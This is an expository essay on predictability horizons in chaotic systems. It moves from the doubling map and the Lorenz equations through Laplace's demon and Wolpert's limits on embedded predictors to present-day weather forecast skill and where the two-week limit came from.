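# Predictability horizons in chaotic systems: how far ahead any forecaster can see

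## How can a system obey exact laws and still be unpredictable?

A predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which nobody can usefully forecast the exact state of a system. Forecasters define it either as the time at which a forecast's error reaches a stated tolerance or as the time at which the forecast is no better than climatology, the system's long-run statistics for the place and season. Such horizons exist even where the laws are exact and leave nothing to chance. Weather is the standard example. Physicists have had the basic equations of moving air for well over a century, but nobody can say where a particular storm will be two months from now.

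This behaviour is called chaos, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. In *The Essence of Chaos*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1993) used the word for processes that look random although precise laws determine them. He allowed for a little true randomness, because stray air currents nudge any real pendulum or flag, but the process had to be one that would still look random without it.

### States, rules and attractors

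The state of a system is its condition at one instant, written as a list of numbers. A simple pendulum needs two numbers, the position and the speed of the bob. The global weather model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was running in late 1991 needed about five million. A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a fixed rule that takes each state to exactly one later state. Mathematicians call the rule a map if it works in steps, and a flow, written as differential equations, if it works continuously. Each state corresponds to a point in phase space, which has one dimension for each number in the list, and the system's history is the path that the point follows as the state changes.

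In a system with friction, paths from very different starting points tend to end up in the same small part of phase space, called the attractor. For an undriven pendulum, the attractor is a single point, which represents the bob hanging at rest. For the atmosphere, it is the set of weather patterns that occur, a tiny fraction of those one could write down.

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different later ones. This is called sensitive dependence, and it requires more than growing errors. Suppose a difference of one unit between two states grows to a hundred units. In a system that is not chaotic, a difference of a hundredth of a unit might grow only to one unit, so a more precise measurement reduces the forecast error proportionally. In a chaotic system, a difference of a hundredth or even a millionth of a unit also eventually grows to a hundred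 units, though it takes longer.

### The doubling map

The simplest example uses one number, x, between 0 and 1. Each step doubles x and keeps only the fractional part: 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4. The rule is exact and involves no randomness.

Now write x in binary, where doubling moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Keeping the fraction then deletes whatever digit has crossed the point. So the state

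0.1011001…

becomes 0.011001…, then 0.11001…, then 0.1001…, and each step uses up one binary digit, or bit, of the starting state. An observer who measures x to ten binary places has an initial-condition error (the gap between the true starting state and the assumed one) of up to about a thousandth. After ten steps the ten known digits are gone, and the observer cannot even say whether x lies above or below one half. A forecast of twenty steps requires a measurement good to one part in a million; forty steps require one part in a trillion.

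In the doubling map, the rule determines the whole future, but the distant future depends on digits of the present state that are far too small for any instrument to measure. Two states that agree in their first thirty binary digits are practically indistinguishable, yet after thirty steps they may be in opposite halves of the interval. Since the digits after the thirtieth can be any sequence, the record of "upper half, lower half" from then on can match any sequence of coin tosses.

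A naive computer simulation of the map also fails. If the machine stores x to fifty binary places, it runs out of digits after fifty steps and prints zero from then on, although almost every true trajectory keeps moving irregularly.

### The rounded restart and the equations of 1963

Lorenz came across sensitive dependence by accident, shortly before he described it at a 1960 symposium in Tokyo. He was testing a claim that linear statistical formulas could forecast as well as any other method. For a fair test he wanted artificial weather that never repeated, because a formula could forecast a repeating pattern perfectly by copying the previous cycle. After many attempts, he found a model that produced such weather, a drastically simplified atmosphere with twelve variables. He ran it on a desk-sized computer in his office, which took about a minute to simulate each day.

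Lorenz had rounded the printed values to three decimal places to fit the output on one line. To see a stretch of the run in more detail, he typed in a line of old output and restarted the machine. An hour later, after two simulated months, the numbers looked nothing like the original ones. He suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but the printouts showed no sudden break. The new values at first repeated the old, then differed by a unit in the last decimal place, and the difference doubled about every four days until no resemblance remained. The rounding had caused the difference. Meteorologists now do this on purpose in what they call a twin experiment. They run one model twice from slightly different states, so that flaws in the model cannot explain why the runs separate.

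The episode belongs to the twelve-variable model, and not to the three equations that made Lorenz famous. Those came in 1961, when his colleague Barry Saltzman showed him a seven-variable model of convection with one solution that refused to settle down. Four of the variables died away, and Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, kept the other three:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

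dz/dt = xy − bz

Lorenz's equations crudely describe a layer of fluid warmed from below. In them, x is the strength of the overturning motion, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. The parameter r represents the strength of the heating, and steady overturning is unstable when r is above about 24.74. Lorenz was somewhat lucky that Saltzman had picked σ to suit water, because with a value suited to air the solutions would have been periodic.

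With these values, the state circles one of two points in slowly widening loops. Each point represents steady overturning in one direction. The state then crosses over and circles the other point, and the number of loops before each crossing follows no regular pattern. Short-range forecasting is still easy, because if the latest peak of z exceeds about 38.5, the next loop will be on the other side. Lorenz found that each peak of z determines the height of the next through a tent-shaped curve, which he idealised as a close variant of the doubling map (double the number if it is below one half; otherwise double it and subtract the result from two). Applying this rule repeatedly produces a sequence in which an error ε in one term grows to 2ᵏε after k terms, as long as the error stays small.

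Errors grow in this system even though it has so much friction that a small blob of starting states keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its volume after one loop. The blob gets thinner in one direction while it stretches in another, and because the motion stays within bounds, the stretched sheet has to fold back over itself. Repeated without end, this produces an attractor made of infinitely many sheets with zero total volume.

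The 1963 paper also contains an argument that applies to far more than its three equations. A system that stays within bounds must sooner or later return very close to a state it has been in before. If close states stayed close, the system would from then on nearly repeat its past. So, leaving aside some transient cases, a bounded system that never settles into repetition must separate states that are close. For the atmosphere, Lorenz concluded that forecasting the distant future is "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly". He acknowledged that perhaps no two sufficiently similar states of the atmosphere had occurred since observations began, in which case its failure to repeat would prove little. He also did not specify how far away the "distant" future was, and the argument allowed for anything from a few days to a few centuries.

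### From a growth rate to a horizon

To get a date one needs the speed at which errors grow. If a very small error δ grows exponentially, its size after time t is

δ(t) = δ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential growth rate over a long trajectory. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The doubling time is (ln 2)/λ, a little over two thirds of that. For the doubling map λ is ln 2 per step.

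A system has one exponent for each of its variables. A tiny sphere of starting states stretches into an ellipsoid over time, and each exponent is the average growth rate of one of the ellipsoid's axes. The Lorenz equations have one positive exponent, one that is zero (a displacement along the path itself neither grows nor shrinks on average) and one that is strongly negative. The largest exponent is the one that matters for forecasts, because almost any error has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component soon dominates.

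Let Δ be the largest error a user of the forecast will tolerate. The horizon T is the time at which the error reaches it, δ e^(λT) = Δ, and so

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The prediction horizon of a chaotic system grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. A tenfold better measurement extends it by a fixed time, (ln 10)/λ, and the next tenfold improvement adds the same amount again. By contrast, the error of a clock that runs at a slightly wrong rate grows linearly, so setting the rate ten times more accurately keeps the clock useful for ten times as long. For the global weather models of the 1980s, Lorenz gives an error-doubling time of about two days, an estimate that still stood in 1990. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at that rate a tenfold better measurement extends the horizon by about 6.6 days.

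| Initial error as a share of the tolerance | Horizon with a two-day doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 39.9 days |

Lorenz's more everyday example is an old-fashioned pinball machine, in which the angle between two nearby paths can easily grow tenfold at each pin. To control which pin the ball hits one bounce later, a player must therefore aim ten times as precisely. Measuring the ball's direction electronically to a thousandth of a degree would extend the forecast by two or three pins.

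The table illustrates the formula and does not predict how good forecasts can get. The formula holds for small errors and a single dominant growth rate. Moderately large errors grow more slowly, since two states on the same attractor can only get so far apart, so a realistic horizon is somewhat longer than the formula implies. The exponent is also an average, so the error may grow faster or slower on a given day. In a flow with motions of many sizes, errors in the small ones may double much faster (in under an hour for a thunderstorm, according to Lorenz), and each tenfold improvement may stop extending the horizon by the same amount. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect and adds no error to the initial one.

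### What remains past the horizon

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can no longer predict the exact state but can still predict many of the system's long-run statistics. In the doubling map, nobody can say where x is once the known digits are used up, but for almost every starting point x spends half of its steps in the upper half of the interval and a tenth of them in any given tenth. The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so over a long run the fluid overturns in each direction half of the time, whatever its starting state. Lorenz remarked in 1963 that the statistics of turbulence are also often regular where its details are not. Climatology consists of averages, frequencies and probabilities of this kind.

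Forecasters use ensemble forecasts for the long stretch of lead times between those that allow a sharp forecast and those where only climatology is left. They run the model from a dozen or more versions of today's state, all compatible with the observations. If the runs stay together, any one of them is likely to be fairly good. If they scatter, the forecaster can still read them as probabilities. Once they have scattered as widely as states drawn at random from the attractor, the ensemble carries no more information than climatology. Lorenz, writing when this was still called Monte Carlo forecasting, correctly expected it to become the normal procedure as computers grew more powerful.

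One system can also have several horizons, depending on what one forecasts. High above the equator, the winds blow from the east for about a year and then from the west for about a year. Lorenz notes that one can forecast these winds reasonably well for most days a cycle or two ahead, while storms in the same atmosphere become unpredictable within weeks. Because the cycles vary in length, he presumes that they are chaotic too, but on a much longer timescale.

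Rounding errors in a computer simulation can distort long-run averages as well as individual paths. For some chaotic systems, simulated averages are not guaranteed to be even roughly right.

### The entropy rate

Suppose that instead of measuring once, the observer keeps measuring to hold the error at a constant size. In the doubling map, each step doubles the error, so the observer must learn one new binary digit per step to cancel the growth. If the observer learns less than that, the error grows, however good the first measurement was. The rate at which an observer must gain information to keep the error constant is the system's entropy rate, or Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy.

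For a large class of chaotic systems, the entropy rate equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, and in general it cannot exceed that sum. Dividing by ln 2 converts the rate to bits, so a direction in which errors double every two days adds half a bit per day. The horizon depends only on the direction in which errors grow fastest, while the entropy rate adds up the growth in all the unstable directions. A large system with thousands of unstable directions can therefore have the same Lyapunov time as a small one but require thousands of times as much data to track.

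The two ideas are easy to combine when errors grow in only one direction. The first measurement gives log₂(Δ/δ) more bits than the user needs. The system uses up these extra bits at a fixed rate, and the horizon is the time when they run out.

### Carrying more digits

For a mathematical model, a big enough computer would largely remove the unpredictability, because it comes mostly from rounding in the arithmetic. Rounding acts like a small new error in the initial conditions at every step, so each level of precision has its own horizon. Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, cite a comparison of 29 standard numerical methods on the Lorenz equations. With single precision, about seven decimal digits, the methods agreed only up to time 17 or so, in the equations' own units. With double precision, about sixteen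 digits, they agreed up to about 35. Kehlet and Logg's error analysis gives a similar rule, with a computable time of about 2.5 units per significant digit. This corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of roughly 0.92 and a Lyapunov time of 1.1 units.

The remedy requires both more digits and a method whose own approximation error is equally small. By one estimate that Liao and Wang quote, a standard fourth-order method would need about 10¹⁶⁰ years of computing to reach time 1,000 reliably. They instead used a Taylor series of order 3,500, with 4,180 digits, on 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer. The run took nine days and five hours and produced a trajectory up to time 10,000, which a second run with 4,515 digits confirmed. More computing can extend the reliable stretch further, but *On the reliability of computed chaotic solutions of nonlinear differential equations* (2009), which describes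 an earlier run to time 1,200, notes that this stretch is always finite and that the computing time needed rises faster than its length.

But Liao and Wang chose the starting state for the long run, x = −15.8, y = −17.48, z = 35.64, with zeros in every later decimal place. To follow a real system for as long, someone would have to measure its state to 4,000 digits. An extra digit takes a little more memory and time in a computer, but measuring one takes an instrument ten times more precise, and no instrument can measure anything to even a hundred digits.

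Liao and Wang tested the effect of an uncertainty far smaller than any weather station's. They ran the equations from three starting states whose z values lay 10⁻²⁰ apart, carrying 1,000 digits so that rounding played no part. Each trajectory was reliable to time 1,000, but the three agreed with one another only to time 51, about where the horizon formula puts the limit. Liao and Wang chose so small a gap because random molecular motion blurs the temperature of even a very large volume of air by about that much, and they infer that the long trajectory may have no physical meaning. That inference goes further than three equations for an idealised fluid can really support, but the runs do show that an error in the twentieth decimal place of the starting state can cut a forecast from 1,000 time units to 51, even with a perfect model and nearly exact arithmetic.

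## What did Laplace's demon promise, and what did chaos change?

In the opening pages of his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace had already put the idea forward in 1773, and the Jesuit astronomer Roger Boscovich had published something similar in 1758. Liao and Wang's computer, with its perfect model and almost exact arithmetic, lacked only an exact starting state from nature.

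Laplace began his book on probability with the demon, a being that has no use for probability, to explain what probability is. He wrote that a molecule of air moves as lawfully as a planet, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance. Probability, in his view, reflects partly this ignorance and partly our knowledge. He thought that the human mind, despite its success in astronomy, would always remain infinitely far from the demon, so the common reading of the passage as a prediction of what science would achieve is mistaken.

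The demon needs exact laws, an exact state and unlimited powers of calculation. The state must include velocities, which the passage omits, because in Newton's mechanics positions alone do not determine the future. Chaos leaves the laws unchanged and does not hinder the demon, which knows the state exactly, but it greatly increases how much any other forecaster has to know and calculate. Where errors grow only in proportion to time, as in a clock that runs slightly fast, forecasting a million steps ahead as accurately as one step ahead requires data a million times as accurate, which is only about twenty more binary digits. In the doubling map, it requires about a million more digits.

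### Doubts from Maxwell to Lighthill

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell raised the problem in 1873, in a talk on free will to an essay club in Cambridge. He distinguished two maxims that people often confuse. The first is that the same causes always produce the same effects, which Maxwell thought was of little use because nothing ever happens twice. The second is that similar causes produce similar effects. Practical prediction relies on the second maxim, but it fails wherever a system is unstable, for example when frost has loosened a rock on a mountainside or a spark sets fire to a forest. Maxwell concluded that such conditions make prediction impossible if we know the present only approximately, but he thought they were exceptions in a mostly stable world.

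Henri Poincaré found a much more pervasive kind of instability in the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under their mutual gravity. His paper on it won a prize from the King of Sweden in 1889, but he discovered a serious mistake while the journal was preparing it for print. In a suitable cross-section of phase space, the states that approach an unstable periodic orbit in the distant future form one curve, and the states that came away from it in the distant past form another. Poincaré had assumed that the two curves joined smoothly. In general they cross, and a single crossing implies infinitely many, because the rule of motion carries each crossing point to another one. The corrected paper of 1890 described an endless tangle of curves, in which neighbouring states follow very different paths.

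In 1898 Jacques Hadamard studied a particle that glides without friction on a surface curved like a saddle at every point. The particle follows a geodesic, the straightest path that the surface allows. Hadamard proved that some geodesics remain in a bounded region forever, but that an arbitrarily small change in the starting direction can turn one of them into a path that runs off to infinity.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained what this meant for physics in 1906. He asked readers to imagine the surface as a bull's forehead, with horns and ears that stretch out without end. One path circles a horn forever, while another circles it a number of times and then runs off along it. A real measurement can only narrow the starting direction to a range, and however small the range around a path that stays, it also includes directions whose paths escape. Duhem concluded that the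 mathematician's deduction, though perfectly exact, would always be useless to a physicist.

Poincaré returned to the subject in a chapter on chance in *Science and Method* (1908). He wrote that when a cause too small to notice has a large, obvious effect, we attribute the effect to chance. In his weather example, a difference of a tenth of a degree at some point determines where a cyclone strikes, but the forecaster does not know about it. He suggested that this is why people think it natural to pray for rain but ridiculous to pray for an eclipse.

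Much of the idea was therefore in place half a century before Lorenz's rounded restart. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl (2009) writes in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* that many of the formal definitions and measures of chaos also date from before the 1960s. The change after 1960 was that researchers found a great many systems that met the definitions, some of them very simple.

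In a 1986 lecture to the Royal Society, the fluid dynamicist James Lighthill apologised, on behalf of everyone who worked in mechanics, for having misled the educated public about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws. He said that admiration for Newtonian mechanics had led his predecessors to generalise wrongly about predictability.

### A fixed future and a known one

Determinism was the wrong thing to apologise for, because sensitive dependence does not contradict it. A system is deterministic if any two of its histories that agree at one time also agree at all later times. Sensitive dependence means that histories that start out slightly different diverge quickly.

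How far ahead someone can predict a system depends on what they can measure and compute, what they want to know, and how much error they can tolerate. Chaos shows only that a future can be fixed without being knowable as accurately as we like through reasonable effort, which was easy to overlook before chaos became familiar. The statistician Leonard Smith argues in *Disentangling Uncertainty and Error* (2000) that chaos sets no limit in advance on predictability. Given a perfect model, a forecaster can work out how accurately the starting state must be known for any chosen lead time and tolerance. The required accuracy may be four thousand digits, but it is finite. Whether anyone could measure a real system that finely is a question for quantum and thermal physics, and whether anyone has a perfect model is a separate question.

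### Did chaos bring a new kind of unpredictability?

It is not obvious what chaos added if chaotic systems are still deterministic and Maxwell already knew that small causes can have large effects. Werndl looked for a form of unpredictability that all chaotic systems have and other deterministic systems lack, and she rejected the usual candidates.

The most popular candidate is rapid or exponential error growth. But errors also double at every step under a rule that doubles x and never discards the whole-number part, and nobody would call that system chaotic. A one per cent error stays a one per cent error, so for many purposes the forecast remains excellent. One could exclude this case by requiring the states to stay within bounds. Werndl replies that some chaotic systems are unbounded, and that errors in a chaotic system need not grow exponentially over any given finite period. The Lyapunov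 exponent is only an average, and the Lorenz attractor has regions where errors shrink for a while.

Under another proposed definition, which leaves out how fast errors grow, a system is unpredictable if no starting accuracy, however fine, keeps the error small forever. This is too broad because it includes bounded systems that are entirely regular, such as a frictionless pendulum. A wider swing takes slightly longer, so two pendulums released from almost the same height eventually drift completely out of step.

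The philosopher Peter Smith thought chaos was new in combining large-scale order with small-scale disorder. We can predict that the state will end up on the attractor, but not where on it. Werndl objects that many chaotic systems have no attractor. Friction-free mechanical systems, for instance, preserve volume in phase space, so they can't have attractors.

Her own answer starts from a property called mixing. A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads until every part of the glass contains the same share of it. In a mixing system, any bundle of starting states spreads through phase space in this way. Write p(B) for the long-run probability of finding the system in some region B, and let A be any region of non-zero probability where it might have been n steps earlier. The system is mixing if, for every choice of A and B,

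p(B now | A n steps ago) → p(B) as n → ∞.

Werndl argues that chaos can simply be defined as mixing, and she checks that this definition correctly classifies the standard chaotic and non-chaotic systems. The new implication of chaos is then that all sufficiently old information is practically irrelevant. For any event and any margin ε, knowing that the system was in any given set of states long enough ago changes the probability of the event by less than ε. In the doubling map, a measurement to ten binary digits is irrelevant in this sense after ten steps.

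This is close to one definition of a predictability horizon, the time at which a forecast is no better than climatology. But the definition of mixing does not specify when that time comes. A finer measurement means a smaller region A, which generally takes longer to become irrelevant, but the definition does not specify how much longer. Werndl accepts that some mixing systems have no positive Lyapunov exponent. Her counterexamples only slightly weaken the older answer for the atmosphere, because its states stay within bounds and small errors grow quickly on average.

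Mixing does not limit the demon's predictions either, because the condition applies only to regions of non-zero probability. A real measurement can only narrow the state down to such a region, but the demon knows the exact point, which has probability zero in the doubling map or the Lorenz system.

### Predictors inside the world

We can imagine Laplace's intellect observing the world from outside, but a physical predictor is part of the world it predicts. This causes a difficulty unrelated to error growth.

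The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine could completely predict its own future, even in a world of purely classical physics. According to Izolda Takács, who writes on free will and prediction, he based this on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. The difficulty also has a more mechanical explanation. The machine needs a full description of its present state, but storing that description changes the state, and recording the change changes it again.

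In the 1960s Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay discussed a sharper case. Suppose a computer must announce at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon, and somebody has wired the lamp to do the opposite of the announcement. No announcement can be correct, so better data and faster processors don't help. Yet everything here may be fully determined. An outside observer who doesn't communicate with the system could foresee both the announcement and the state of the lamp. The computer itself could predict correctly if it wrote its answer where the lamp's circuit couldn't read it. Takács concludes from the paradox that determinism contradicts itself. That conclusion seems too strong, because the example shows only that the computer cannot reveal a true prediction to this lamp.

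The physicist David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned this sort of argument into theorems. Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- the setup X, which covers the question and whatever data and program go into the device;
- the conclusion Y, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

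Let Γ be some quantity, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is clear or cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value of Γ, some setup makes it correctly answer "does Γ have this value?" in every history that contains that setup.

No device can infer everything, because none can infer its own conclusion, Y. One of the questions it would have to answer is "will your answer be no?", and a correct answer would require Y = −Y. The question can also be rephrased to be about the outside world. Deterministic laws carry every state of the universe in which the device's display shows "yes" at eleven o'clock to some state at noon, and these noon states form a set. The device is asked beforehand whether the universe at noon will be outside that set, and it displays its answer at eleven. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe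 will be outside, so it is wrong either way. It would be wrong even if someone had typed the correct answer into its program.

Wolpert's other main theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other if they can be set up independently, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose they could. Then the first device could answer "is the other one's conclusion yes?", so it has a setup that guarantees its conclusion Y₁ equals the other's conclusion Y₂. The second could answer "is the other one's conclusion no?", so it has a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the devices are independent, some history contains both setups, and in that history Y₁ = −Y₁, which is impossible. A team of demons with an overseer who picks the right one for each question would not avoid these limits. As Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising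 from a formalization of knowledge*, the whole team counts as one device, so the earlier theorem applies to it.

The assumptions are very weak. A device gets credit even for answers that are right by accident, and its computing power is unlimited. This makes the impossibility results hard to evade, but they rule out less than one might expect. They concern guaranteed correctness, although Wolpert also proves a probabilistic version that limits the product of the accuracies with which two devices infer each other. Wolpert also shows that some device can infer any single quantity, at least as a mathematical object, so the theorems do not exclude a machine that is always right about the sky over Greenwich. Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense".

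He also dismisses part of Popper's argument as formally meaningless and rejects MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of its own disclosure. Engineers routinely design controllers that do this. If a road would have a 60-minute delay without a forecast, and each minute of announced delay keeps enough drivers at home to cut the real delay by half a minute, then announcing 60 minutes would reduce the delay to 30 and make the forecast wrong. A forecast of 40 minutes would come true, because announcing it would cut the delay by 20. No forecast about the contrary lamp stays true once announced, so a computer that must announce its forecast cannot predict the lamp.

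None of these results about embedded predictors depends on chaos. Wolpert's theorems hold even in a finite classical universe where errors never grow, and they set no horizon, since the device cannot correctly answer the awkward question even if it concerns the past. The limits that Maxwell, Duhem and Werndl describe depend on unstable dynamics together with inexact knowledge, and better measurement can often push them further into the future. Publishing a storm's track does not change its course, so weather forecasters deal mainly with chaos. But depositors who read that their bank is about to fail may well make it fail, so even an economist with perfect data would need to find a forecast that stays true after publication.

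## How far ahead can the weather be forecast, and where does the two-week figure come from?

Weather forecasters know their own horizon better than forecasters of any other chaotic system, because they issue forecasts every day and soon see how each one turned out. A single forecast of the large-scale weather pattern now stays useful for roughly nine or ten days, and a good ensemble forecast does detectably better than climatology for about three weeks. The often-quoted two-week limit is older than either figure and comes from a 1966 report, which extrapolated from an early computer model.

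### From observations to an ensemble

Observations from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites leave large gaps, and every instrument has errors. Forecasters therefore start from the previous forecast for the same hour and adjust it towards the new observations, giving more weight to sources whose errors are usually smaller. The result, called the analysis, is their best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. To make a reanalysis, they run one fixed version of this procedure over decades of old observations.

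A model then carries the analysis forward in time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which leads most international comparisons, uses a physics-based model called the IFS. It solves the equations of moving air on a grid with points about 9 km apart and represents anything smaller, such as a single cloud, with simplified formulas.

ECMWF runs the model 51 times, once from the analysis and 50 times from slightly altered versions of it. Some alterations are patterns that its scientists calculate will grow especially fast, and others reflect uncertainty in the observations. ECMWF also randomly varies the formulas for small-scale processes from run to run to allow for model error, which is the difference between how the model and the real atmosphere evolve from the same state. In a well-tuned ensemble, the spread of the runs around their mean matches, on average,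 the error of that mean.

### How to score a forecast

The usual test of a forecast is the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level. This height is around 5.5 km, and its rises and dips trace the large highs and lows that steer the weather. Write f for the forecast height at a grid point, a for the height in the analysis made later for that time, and c for climatology. In its simplest form, the anomaly correlation is

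r = Σ(f − c)(a − c) / √[Σ(f − c)² × Σ(a − c)²]

where the sums run over all grid points, weighted by area. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a weather map drawn at random from the same season scores about 0. Without subtracting c, a forecaster would get credit for knowing that the Arctic is colder than Spain.

By custom, forecasters treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. The number is a convention, but there is some sense in it. If the forecast anomalies are as large on average as the real ones, with variance σ², the mean squared error of the forecast is

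2σ²(1 − r).

Forecasting climatology every day gives a mean squared error of σ². A single forecast's error is 20% smaller than that when r is 0.6, but larger once r falls below 0.5. When r reaches zero, the error is twice as large as climatology's, because the forecast still predicts storms, but in the wrong places.

The formula works well on real forecasts. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) gives five-day anomaly correlations for temperatures near the ground in 2025 of 0.88 in the US Midwest and 0.76 in Siberia. From these, the formula implies typical errors of 49% and 69% of the normal variation, and the measured errors were 47% and 67%.

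An ensemble gives probabilities, so it needs a different score. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, and let H(x) be 0 below the observed temperature and 1 from there upwards. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

and lower is better. For a single forecast it equals the absolute error. A forecaster cannot expect to improve the score by stating probabilities that differ from what they really believe, which is why meteorologists trust it for comparing ensembles.

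### Skill in 2025 and 2026

Meteorologists often sum up progress since about 1980 as a day per decade, meaning that a six-day forecast today is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. ECMWF's five-day errors for temperature about 1.5 km up have fallen by 40% since 1985, according to Haiden, while errors near the ground, measured at weather stations, fell by 25% in 30 years. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report that the share of ensemble forecasts with large errors in near-surface temperature, defined as a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) above 5 °C, fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

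Year-to-year changes in forecast skill are harder to interpret, because the weather is more predictable in some years than in others. ECMWF partly corrects for this by comparing its forecasts with those of ERA5, an older, frozen version of its system. By that comparison, an upgrade in November 2024 clearly improved the forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that it brought the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. But ECMWF's main headline score, the lead time at which a single forecast's anomaly correlation drops below 0.8, showed no clear improvement.

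Machine-learning models have improved forecasts further. They learn from decades of reanalysis how one state of the atmosphere usually leads to the next, but they still start from an ordinary analysis. ECMWF has run such a model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025, and as a 51-member ensemble since July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report that its medium-range errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the IFS, and that it forecasts rainfall equally well half a day to a day further ahead. For single forecasts of the upper-air pattern, Haiden and colleagues put the gain from machine learning at about a third of a day. AIFS also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the IFS does, but makes the storms too weak.

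The German weather service's results are more mixed. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, compared the service's physics-based model with its own machine-learning model, AICON, which it has used since March 2026. AICON did better on most surface variables in the first few days, but worse on the height of pressure surfaces and, after about day two, on surface pressure. These weaker results were partly due to how the team chose to train it. A coarser test version, trained on errors over 24 hours rather than three, beat the physics-based model on most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But it smoothed away detail at scales below 1,000 km, so the team did not use that training method for the operational model.

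Such blurring lowers squared error, because a forecast that puts a storm slightly out of place is penalized twice, once where the storm occurs and once where it was forecast. So smoothness probably explains part of the lead of single machine-learning forecasts. It explains much less well why the AIFS ensemble also beats the IFS ensemble on CRPS.

### The five-day doubling time of 1966

In the mid-1960s, meteorologists were considering a worldwide observing campaign, and a US National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney studied whether it would be worthwhile. The panel used several early models of the global circulation for twin experiments. It relied most on the one that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built in Los Angeles, in which small errors doubled in about five days. From this doubling time, the panel concluded in 1966 that the weather could be forecast at most about two weeks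 ahead in winter and somewhat further ahead in summer.

An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The two-week estimate therefore fits a starting error about a seventh of the size that makes a forecast worthless, which was roughly what the observations of the time allowed. On this reasoning, halving the starting error would have added five days. The panel calculated a horizon for one quality of data and did not show that better data could never extend it.

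Some of the report's other results also suggested limits other than two weeks. In one set of runs, the northern hemisphere remained partly predictable for 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, errors took about ten days to double during the first month and six or seven days after that. The panel discounted the first month because the simulated flow was almost periodic then, unlike the real atmosphere.

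Later studies also shortened the five-day doubling time. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) traces the estimates from three days (Smagorinsky, 1969) to about two days (Lorenz, 1982) and as little as a day and a half (Adrian Simmons and Anthony Hollingsworth, 2002). With a two-day doubling time, the panel's sevenfold growth takes less than six days, and a two-week horizon requires a starting error 128 times smaller than the tolerance. Simmons and Hollingsworth nevertheless found signs of skill up to about three weeks ahead, after correcting for their model's bias. The two-week figure survived the shorter doubling times because starting errors had shrunk as well.

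### What Lorenz did and did not show

In *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) review Lorenz's work from the 1960s and argue that he did not prove the two-week limit, although he is often credited with doing so. His 1963 paper did not give a limit in days for forecasting the atmosphere.

For one of his 1969 estimates, Lorenz searched old weather maps for analogues, pairs of days with similar weather, and treated one day of each pair as the other plus an error. The record was far too short to contain very close pairs, so he had to assume how small errors would grow, based on how large ones did. This gave a doubling time of less than three days. Another estimate, 16.8 days, came from a model with motions of many sizes. Shen and colleagues object that this model consists of 21 linear equations for a two-dimensional flow. It has no friction,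 and it leaves out the process by which storms outside the tropics draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air.

Lorenz knew that his assumptions were shaky. In 1969 he estimated that the atmosphere could be predicted perhaps three weeks ahead, but he was reluctant to name a maximum without a safety factor. Smagorinsky concluded in the same year that the limit was at least three weeks. By 1982 Lorenz thought that forecasts of instantaneous weather patterns could beat guesswork nearly two weeks ahead. In the 1990s he added that some elements of the weather are predictable more than a month ahead, at least in the sense that a forecaster can rule out most weather situations for a date that far off. His main example was El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific.

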